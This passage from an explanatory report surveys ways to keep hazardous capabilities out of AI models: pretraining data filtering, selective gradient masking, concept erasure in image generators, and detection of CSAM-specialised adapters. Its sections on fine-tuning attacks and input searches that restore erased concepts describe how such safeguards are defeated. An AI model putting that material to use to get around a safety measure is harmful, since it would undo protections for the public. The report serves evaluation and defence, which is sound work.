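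O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on 1.7-billion-weight models from one of these projects. The filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can suppress knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. A model can learn to write insults from ordinary text, for example, because they require no rare facts. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence against filtering for propensities comes from small models.

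Many harmful abilities also draw on ordinary knowledge. Writing a fraudulent bank email takes only good prose and some understanding of how banks write to customers. A filter that removed everything that helps with writing one would remove much of what makes the model useful. OpenAI similarly wrote in its GPT-4o system card that filtering alone can't address harms that depend on context.

Filters also select text by subject, which only roughly indicates what the text teaches. Ideally, Rathi and Radford would remove only the text that directly improves a dangerous capability, but they had to train their classifier to recognise related knowledge instead. Such a filter will remove harmless text about a virus and keep a general lesson in laboratory technique that someone could misuse.

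### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic has tested filtering on a wider range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, August 2025).

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

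Chen and colleagues also used the two classifiers together, and a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the documents written by Claude differed too much from real training text, so a filter's high score on them was a poor guide to its performance on real data. A developer who tested filters only on synthetic documents might have chosen the one that failed to lower the model's score on weapons questions.

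With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The share of the lead over guessing that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter therefore removed about a third of the measured knowledge. At the same threshold, the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics. But the unfiltered model scored close to chance on the weapons questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

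### When the filter misses something

Even a good filter can miss a lot of hazardous text. If a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion tokens of hazardous text, a filter that catches 98% of it leaves 20 million for the model to learn from. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens worked better as models grew, but they warn that very large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses.

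Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can later delete. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight w. The size and direction of the change depend on the gradient g, which measures how the loss responds to that weight. Gradient routing multiplies g by a mask m that depends on the example x:

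w ← w − η · m(x) · g

Here η is the step size. In most of their applications m is either 1, which lets the example change the weight, or 0, which prevents it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small group of weights for the forget domain and sort the training text into three groups. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the program switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

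The method's advantage over filtering is that it can also handle hazardous text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, they respond most strongly to new text about it. Unlabelled documents on that subject then mostly change those weights, so deleting the weights also removes most of what the model learned from those documents.

To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

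965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. With SGTM, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but commercial models are far larger.

A second experiment used Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to be removed. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were likely to contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that included biology articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. The last column of the table shows the capability lost on related subjects, measured as the share of training computation an unfiltered model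 could do without and still match the model being tested.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore performance | Loss on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | – |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 38% |

SGTM was no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it reduced performance less in medicine, chemistry and earth science. On general subjects, the SGTM model performed as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less computation. Both filters improved performance on general subjects, because the training time saved on biology went to more text about history and culture.

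Some of SGTM's resistance to reversal may come from its slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match that performance, SGTM took about as long to reverse as the weak filter. Biology performance also recovered faster at first than with the weak filter, so SGTM probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

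SGTM also produces two models from one training run. The developer could give trusted users the model with the reserved weights intact and everyone else the model without them. In the standard setup, though, even the model with those weights was poor at biology, because so few weights were allowed to learn it. Looser settings made that model much better at biology, and deleting the reserved weights still removed most of the knowledge.

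The largest of these models had 254 million weights, too few for meaningful scores on WMDP, so the results show how well the models predict text and don't directly measure any dangerous ability. Like filtering, SGTM is probably vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, as Shilov and colleagues expect. Anthropic, which has tested a method called GRAM for controlling access to sensitive capabilities, adds that some of these capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

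### What do developers disclose?

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data by August 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. None had said precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filter worked.

In its GPT-4o card, OpenAI listed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the things it filtered out of the training data. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition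 and worries about copyright.

A more recent document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is less specific about subjects. Prepared for the EU, it describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, classifiers and digital fingerprints of known files to avoid or remove illegal content, but gives no amounts or error rates. In the training data section of Astra's system card, the only purpose OpenAI names for its data processing pipeline is reducing personal information.

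These descriptions would fit a filter as broad as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed 8% of documents, or one that removed almost nothing. To tell which, outsiders would need to know at least how much text the developer removed and how models trained with and without that text scored on the same test. Outsiders can run the fine-tuning attack on an open-weight model themselves, but they can't compare the result with an unfiltered version's unless the developer releases one, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

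## Can a concept be kept out of an image generator?

Data filtering kept specialist biology out of a language model because few documents contain it and the model couldn't infer what was missing. Prohibited pictures are harder to prevent because a generator can combine elements that appear in millions of harmless ones. A developer can still try to remove one of those elements, either by filtering the training pictures or by using concept erasure after training.

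### Turning the denoiser away from a concept

Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called guidance. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two estimates points towards whatever the prompt describes, and the program moves the picture further in that direction than the prompted estimate alone would.

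Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses the guidance for one concept. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser, ε₀, and fine-tunes another copy, ε_θ. For a concept c, such as "golf ball", each round of training has four steps:

1. The model in training partly draws a golf ball, which gives a noisy picture x.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in x with the prompt, ε₀(x, c), and without it, ε₀(x).
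3. The program computes a target on the opposite side: target = ε₀(x) − η · [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)], where η sets the strength.
4. Training changes the weights so that ε_θ(x, c) moves closer to the target.

Suppose each estimate had only two numbers, (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 2) with it. The difference is (0, 2), so with η = 1 the target is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2). After training, the words "golf ball" push the picture away from golf balls as strongly as they used to pull it towards them. The method needs no photographs of golf balls, because the original model supplies the estimates.

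### Solving for new attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, has no training loop. It edits the cross-attention layers, where a matrix W turns each vector c from the prompt into vectors that the denoiser uses. The developer picks a harmless replacement c′ for each word to erase, lists other words to keep, and looks for the W that minimises

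Σ_erase ‖W c − W₀ c′‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c − W₀ c‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum makes an erased word produce what its replacement used to produce, and the second holds the listed words in place. This is the same kind of problem as fitting a line to points, so a formula gives the answer directly:

W = [Σ_erase W₀ c′ cᵀ + Σ_keep W₀ c cᵀ] · [Σ_erase c cᵀ + Σ_keep c cᵀ]⁻¹

The program computes this for each cross-attention layer and swaps in the new matrices. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), which proposes another edit of this kind, reports that both edits take only a few seconds.

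A small example shows where side effects can come from. Suppose the word vectors are (1, 0) for "couch", (0.8, 0.6) for "chair" and (0.6, 0.8) for "stool". If the original matrix W₀ is (1, 0), the outputs are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The developer wants to change the output for "couch" to 0 and keep "chair" at 0.8, and the matrix (0, 1.33) does both. But it also changes "stool" from 0.6 to 1.07, because the developer didn't list "stool" as a word to preserve.

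### Is an erased concept gone?

ESD and UCE change how the model responds to a prompt, but neither directly penalises the ability to draw the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls this guidance-based avoidance. The model can still draw a golf ball, for example, but the prompt "golf ball" no longer produces one. Destruction-based removal instead makes the model unlikely to draw golf balls at all, so the prompt produces the nearest thing the model can still draw.

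Gradient ascent is of the second kind, since it trains the denoiser to do worse on the concept. So is the Task Vector method, which has two steps. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights θ in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − α · (θ_tuned − θ)

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They asked the edited models for each concept by name, then tried to bring it back. In one test, a program searched for an input that produced the concept. In another, the edited model finished a picture that the original model had begun. A third test added extra noise during generation and kept whichever of several results most resembled the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, and the last column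 gives the share of pictures of unrelated concepts that were correct.

| Method | Asked by name | Input search | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u (wider changes to the denoiser) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
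| ESD-x (cross-attention only) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

Every method passes the first test a developer would try. But after Unified Concept Editing (UCE) had seemed to remove the concepts, the input search got the model to draw recognisable versions of them nearly as often as the original model did, which was about 78% of the time.

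The methods that best resisted attempts to recover the erased concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of one kind of picture distorts similar pictures. But the tradeoff varies a lot between methods. The input search recovered the concept from ESD-u half as often as from ESD-x, while ESD-u's score on unrelated concepts was less than a point lower. A developer who accepts UCE's weak protection to avoid side effects may be overlooking a method with a better tradeoff.

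A single test can also mislead. STEREO held up well against the input search and extra noise, but when it finished pictures that the original model had started, the concept appeared in a fifth of them. Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a hidden part of a picture, and all seven methods scored between 62% and 69%. That result is weak evidence about erasure, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that had never been hidden.

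How often an erased concept reappears also depends on the randomness of sampling. ESD and UCE almost never let the concept through with the usual sampler, which adds noise only at the start. With another standard sampler, which adds noise at every step, they let it through 13% to 20% of the time. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives any remaining trace of a concept a positive chance of reappearing, but they assume that a trace remains and don't prove it.

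### Damage around the erased concept

Erasing a concept such as "car" from an image generator should also remove its variants but leave related concepts intact. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, SEE, to check both. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each object has 64 prompts that combine it with sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car", which makes 5,056 prompts in total. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt for each of six erasure methods and checked the results with image classifiers and question-answering models.

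| Model | Erased concept and its variants still appear | Other concepts appear when requested | Attribute moves to another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

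Even the most thorough method left the concept in almost a quarter of the pictures. Prompts produced the erased concept more often the further they were from its bare name. For example, after every method, the image generator no longer drew a bird when the prompt was "bird" but still drew one when it was "red bird".

Erasure did the most damage to permitted concepts that were close to the target. After Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", no method left the model able to draw a blue chair. ESD and SPM erased less thoroughly than UCE and also had worse side effects, so these results don't show the clear trade-off between thorough erasure and side effects that Lu and colleagues found. ESD also did far more harm relative to UCE than in the earlier comparison. Which method looks best depends partly on how close the test concepts are to the erased one.

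Image generators sometimes give one object's colour or material to another. As a side effect, erasure raised the rate of these errors by 17 to 26 percentage points, as shown in the last column of the table. For example, when a model that could no longer draw a bench was given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, it drew a wooden bird. The word "wooden" still affected the picture, but its attention had moved to the bird, the only object left.

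Erasing a broad category worked worst. After the methods had erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, still produced recognisable vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, every method still allowed recognisable images more than 80% of the time. A developer could also erase the members of a category, and Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them together. But someone would have to list the members, which is feasible for couches but much less so for "weapon" or "nudity", because people can describe those in many ways.

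### Do the methods work on newer generators?

The Stable Diffusion versions in these experiments have separate cross-attention layers, which UCE edits and ESD-x retrains. FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3 instead use a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, without separate cross-attention layers. They read the prompt with two kinds of text encoder, CLIP and T5. They also use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction a noisy picture should move instead of the noise in it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) says that these differences prevent most existing methods from carrying over directly.

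Researchers disagree on how serious the obstacle is. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* calls ESD incompatible with flow matching because ESD works on predicted noise, and it applies its own edit to FLUX's embedding layers instead of the attention layers. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), however, includes versions of ESD, UCE and MACE adapted to FLUX in its comparison. The disagreement is probably more about engineering than principle, because ESD's formula needs only one prediction with the prompt and one without, and these don't have to be predictions of noise.

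A simpler approach is to change only the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure* trained a CLIP encoder to lose a concept, then put that encoder into FLUX without further training. Nudity fell by nearly 50%, and images matched ordinary prompts as well as before.

*TEA* (2026) did something similar with CLIP and T5 encoders that it had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Much more of the erased content survived on FLUX than on either version of Stable Diffusion it tested, with a rate of 48.10% on one of three benchmarks. The paper treats that figure with caution because it differed greatly from the other two. The approach has a more basic weakness on open-weight models, because the original encoders are public and users can remove the protection by switching back to them.

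*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts at once from FLUX. It trains a specialist model for each concept, then trains one small add-on to imitate them all, giving extra weight to whichever concept the add-on is handling worst. The paper reports better results than earlier methods. Most of this work is only months old, and the inventors of each method ran the tests themselves, so it is too early to say that erasure works as well on FLUX as on older models, where it was already far from complete.

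### Early attempts at filtering the pictures

Filtering the training data avoids the question of what remains in the weights, provided that the filter finds everything. In the most drastic example, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data of a model called GLIDE. Creţu and colleagues recount that nobody on the team could then get the model to draw a person, even in a harmless image. The filter worked, but few customers would want a model with that limitation.

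Stability AI tried a narrower filter for Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022. The filter left out pictures that a classifier had rated as very likely to be sexual. Later studies found that the model could still produce explicit pictures.

Many users complained that Stable Diffusion 2 drew human bodies badly and blamed the filter. That is plausible, since nude pictures show anatomy that clothes hide. But Stable Diffusion 2 also had a different text encoder and a higher resolution than its predecessor, so comparing the two can't isolate the filter's effect. Isolating it would require models that differ only in their training pictures.

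### Filtering out pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on filtered data to test whether filtering can prevent the generation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model trained without CSAM could still combine children and sexual content, so a developer has to remove one of the two from the training data. Sexual content is hard to define, so the researchers removed images of children, meaning any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings and partial views.

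To find pictures of children, the researchers first tested more than 20 automatic detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, while others searched the captions or asked a model questions about the picture. The best one used both the picture and its caption. In a sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, it found 93.9% of those that showed a child but also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't, and only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

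If a commercial training set has a billion pictures and 7% of them show children, a detector that misses 6% of those would leave more than four million in the data. More accurate detectors can also be too slow and expensive to use. On a second dataset, of 34 million pictures with faces, the most accurate one would have taken over 30 years of continuous running and cost $23,400, so Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper one. It found 87.3% of the pictures of children and left an estimated 519,000 in the data.

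The researchers couldn't legally test the models on CSAM, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like the real target, it combines a child with something that changes how the child looks. They trained models with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same, and paid people to judge the pictures.

The filter made the proxy only slightly harder to produce. Someone using a filtered model needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which implies that at least 22% of single attempts worked. The filter had a clearer effect on the content of the pictures, as raters judged the children in them to be seven to eight years older. This gives a hosted service some protection and could supplement classifiers and account controls, though Creţu and colleagues doubt that a small obstacle would stop determined offenders.

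Filtering lost almost all of its benefit when anyone could change the weights. After a short round of further training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones.

Better detection of prohibited training images wouldn't solve this, because a model can still learn a concept later through fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after brief fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses.

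This is a much worse result than O'Brien and colleagues got with language models, where filtering held up against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The difference is probably that an attacker has less to add to an image generator. A subject like virology consists of thousands of separate facts, while a new character or kind of person is mostly a variation on shapes the generator can already draw.

The proxy makes the exact numbers somewhat uncertain, because glasses are common in photographs and some of the pictures that the detector missed may have shown children wearing them. Pictures of faces also don't test everything that matters for CSAM. But the test models were small and trained on far fewer pictures than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well for larger models, because more pictures of children would get past the filter and larger models combine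 concepts better.

### What else disappears with the pictures?

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes everything else in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for images of playgrounds, women and mothers, which often appear in pictures with children.

The filter made playgrounds harder to generate for the models trained on pictures with faces. Most people in playground photographs are children, so the filter had also removed most of the playground pictures. The models trained on more general pictures did not have this problem, because more than half of that dataset showed no people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

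Requests for "mother" produced older women after filtering, probably because younger mothers tend to appear with small children. Filtering made mothers no harder to generate, and in some models it made them easier to generate. In the models trained on faces, requests for "woman" and "mother" also produced more paintings and fewer photographs. The paper's introduction says that young women became harder to generate for both words, but its detailed results report a change in age only for "mother".

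A general measure of picture quality changed significantly in only two of the comparisons, so a developer who checked only this measure could easily miss a shift in who appears in the pictures.

Some of the damage came from removing harmless pictures that the detector flagged by mistake. With a more precise detector, the models trained on faces generated women and mothers who looked much as they had without filtering. But in the other models, the more precise detector caused new problems, including fewer playgrounds. Larger datasets would probably make playgrounds easier to draw again, because more examples would survive the filter. They wouldn't correct the mothers' ages, because the filter would still remove young mothers more often than old ones.

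### Testing for a crime without committing it

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to make it fail, but doing this for CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other countries, whatever the tester intends. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that the law also hinders ordinary dataset audits, and they list 15 open problems that follow from such limits. Friedrich and colleagues excluded legally prohibited content from their study of unsafe training images.

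A proxy like the child with glasses is legal, but nobody can check how well it represents the prohibited content. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) instead examine what happens inside a model, without producing any images. The team is from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn.

They examine adapters, small files that specialise an image generator for a subject or style. The usual kind comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

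W + ΔW, with ΔW = B · A

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 stores 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Adapters take little computing power to make and are easy to share, and offenders use them to specialise models for CSAM. CivitAI, a large sharing platform, reports hundreds of thousands of new adapters in one month. It uses a form of concept erasure in its own online generator, but according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, it depends on users and outsiders to report harmful uploads.

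Their method, Gaussian probing, starts by feeding random noise into the model with the adapter attached and no prompt. The program records the internal vectors H at chosen layers during T denoising steps, repeats this for m different noise inputs, and takes the average:

Φ = (1/mT) · Σ_j Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

where ν_j is the j-th noise input. The program never runs the decoder that would turn the result into pixels. A simple classifier then learns to tell harmful adapters from harmless ones by their averages.

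Authorised organisations held the illegal adapters for the test, and the researchers neither possessed nor made any. The method caught all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1 Dev. MIT's announcement, published by WebWire in July as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, calls this 100 percent accuracy. The figure measures only how many illegal adapters were caught, and the samples are small. Even if the samples were random, a method that misses about 15% of illegal adapters in the long run could still catch 18 out of 18, and one that misses 4% could catch 74 out of 74.

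False alarms are the larger practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two older models, but 4.21% for FLUX, where security and computing limits had restricted the team to four noise inputs instead of 512. At that rate, a platform that received 100,000 ordinary FLUX adapters in a month would have about 4,200 false alarms to review, and its reviewers couldn't settle doubtful cases by generating a picture. The classifier also flagged a few adult-content adapters, though Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of those may have been trained on illegal pictures.

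Suriyakumar and colleagues tried a classifier that reads the adapter's weights directly, which would take less computation. They found that it was partly measuring the size of the weight changes, which tended to be larger in adapters for adult content. When they altered the files in a simple way that left the adapters' behaviour the same, the classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.92 before the alteration and 0.94 after.

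Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, avoid that shortcut by ignoring size. For each ΔW, the UK AI Security Institute team computes the direction in which the adapter changes the layer's output most, known as the leading left singular vector. In the simplest case, an adapter responds to a cue a by adding a fixed direction w:

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

The leading vector is then w, regardless of the cue or the size of γ. A classifier takes these directions as input and does not need to run the model.

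The researchers used the apparent age of synthetic faces as a harmless proxy, training adapters on children, young people or adults. On the same scale, the classifier separated the three groups with a score of 0.993. It made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and buildings. When an adapter showed its subject only in response to a secret cue, the score for children was still 0.96. The classifier is useful because file descriptions are unreliable. Of 63,288 adapters on one platform, only 21% came with detailed training records, which uploaders can falsify.

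However, this classifier has never been trained or tested on an illegal adapter, and age alone isn't evidence of a crime. The classifier might flag an adapter for family portraits just as easily. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method, and withheld the details. On seven categories of harmless subjects, combining their classifier with Gaussian probing did better than either alone, so a platform could reasonably use both to decide which uploads to examine first.

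Neither method can yet be used to determine whether an original model is safe. Both detect what somebody added to a known generator, and a classifier would have far fewer original models than adapters to learn from. A developer who has filtered out or erased a concept must still use harmless proxies to estimate whether the model could produce the illegal content.

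## What does removal from the weights cost in capability?

Removing a subject from a model's weights can lower the model's performance on unrelated tasks, in neighbouring fields, and in legitimate work inside the removed field. For example, a model with dangerous virology removed might become worse at summarising contracts, at general biology, and at designing vaccines.

Losses on unrelated tasks and in neighbouring fields are side effects that a more precise method can reduce. In earlier experiments, unlearning biology with RMU removed much of a model's general knowledge, and erasing blue couches from an image generator also erased blue chairs. Refusal training has side effects too, but the model keeps the knowledge it refuses to share, and developers can avoid much of the safety tax by rewriting the training examples.

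The developer intends the model to lose capability in the removed field. A model that can't help an attacker with a virus because it never learned about the virus can't help a vaccine researcher either, and more precise removal won't change that. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of small models, and their published sample answers show how complete this loss can be. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, while a filtered model of the same size gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

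MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average can hide damage to a neighbouring field. If all subjects counted equally and accuracy on one fell from 60% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, the average would drop by only 0.6 points.

### Why do neighbouring fields suffer?

Documents about neighbouring fields often contain material from the removed field. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. One page praised a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentioned *E. coli* in passing. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that mention or remove the entire page. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so removing the pages would have needlessly removed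 the other half.

Fields also share internal representations. A model has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. E_i is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept must have a value of at least

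√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) · M)]

If a model represents 12 concepts as directions in four dimensions, at least two of those directions must have a cosine similarity of about 0.43 or more in magnitude. A method that pushes the model's vectors 10 units along one of the two can also move them 4.3 units along the other.

In a toy model of this size, Li and colleagues found that entanglement was about 0.8 for concepts common in the training data and higher for a rare one. The rare concept's entanglement fell as they added more examples of it. They infer that steering a model away from a subject it has barely seen could do a lot of damage elsewhere.

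Imprecise labels add to the problem. The word "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, so a classifier has to use the context and will sometimes be wrong. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this removes more harmless text. Larger models performed better under such an aggressive filter because they learned more from the remaining text, though performance still fell in every case.

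### The trade-off curve

Researchers usually measure these reductions in capability with the average next-token loss on text the model hasn't trained on. The forget loss is the loss on text from the forget domain, and the retain loss is the loss on text from the retain domain. A developer wants the forget loss to be high and the retain loss to be low.

Every removal method has some setting s that controls its strength, such as the threshold of a filter. Each value of s produces a model with two losses, and plotting the points

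(L_retain(s), L_forget(s))

for many values of s gives the method's trade-off curve. One method is better than another if its curve shows a higher forget loss at every level of retain loss.

Testing each method at a single setting is often not enough to compare them. Suppose method A raises the medical loss by 1.0 and the biology loss by 0.3, while method B raises them by 0.5 and 0.1. Method A removes more medical knowledge but also does more damage to biology. To tell which is better, one would have to increase the strength of B until it also raised the medical loss by 1.0, then compare the biology losses.

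Rathi and Radford made this comparison with models of 521 million parameters. They filtered out between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, either as whole documents or individually. Across this range, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

To filter individual tokens, a developer needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal vectors into features that people can describe in words. They found about 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier's F1 score on web pages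 was 0.894.

The training loss includes a mask m_t, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

L = − Σ m_t · log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

Loss masking, the milder version, lets the model read the medical tokens as context, but the model never learns to predict them. Removal, the stricter version, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see it.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the results as a compute slowdown:

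slowdown = C / C₀(L)

where C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical papers, and C₀(L) is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown in medicine was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in the series is well above 20 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend line. Its exact size is less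 certain than the large gap between the two methods.

A slowdown measured on text could exaggerate the effect, because loss masking directly changes the quantity being measured. But the filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When answering common health questions in their own words, the models with token filtering were correct only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model.

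Token filtering had little effect on capabilities outside medicine. It slightly lowered scores on the biology subjects of MMLU and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Answers to everyday instructions were nearly as good as without filtering, though that result comes from one training run. Models this small learn little college biology even without filtering, so the test could have missed a loss that would matter in a larger model. The definition of medicine also included virology, immunology and human physiology, so a biologist who works on any of these would count them as lost.

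A developer has to begin filtering early, because starting 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. The large early gains could also make the intended loss easier to reverse for trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the removed material back into a copy for them without starting from scratch.

### Does a filtered model still learn to refuse?

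Filtering has another cost if, as experiments with toxic text suggested, a model needs to have seen unwanted material to refuse it reliably.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on data selected in different ways. An automatic scorer rated each document for insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. Removing the documents with high scores made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at answering questions and at identifying toxic text. This is probably partly because the filter removed well-written text along with the toxic content, since books were the most toxic source in the data and also among the best written.

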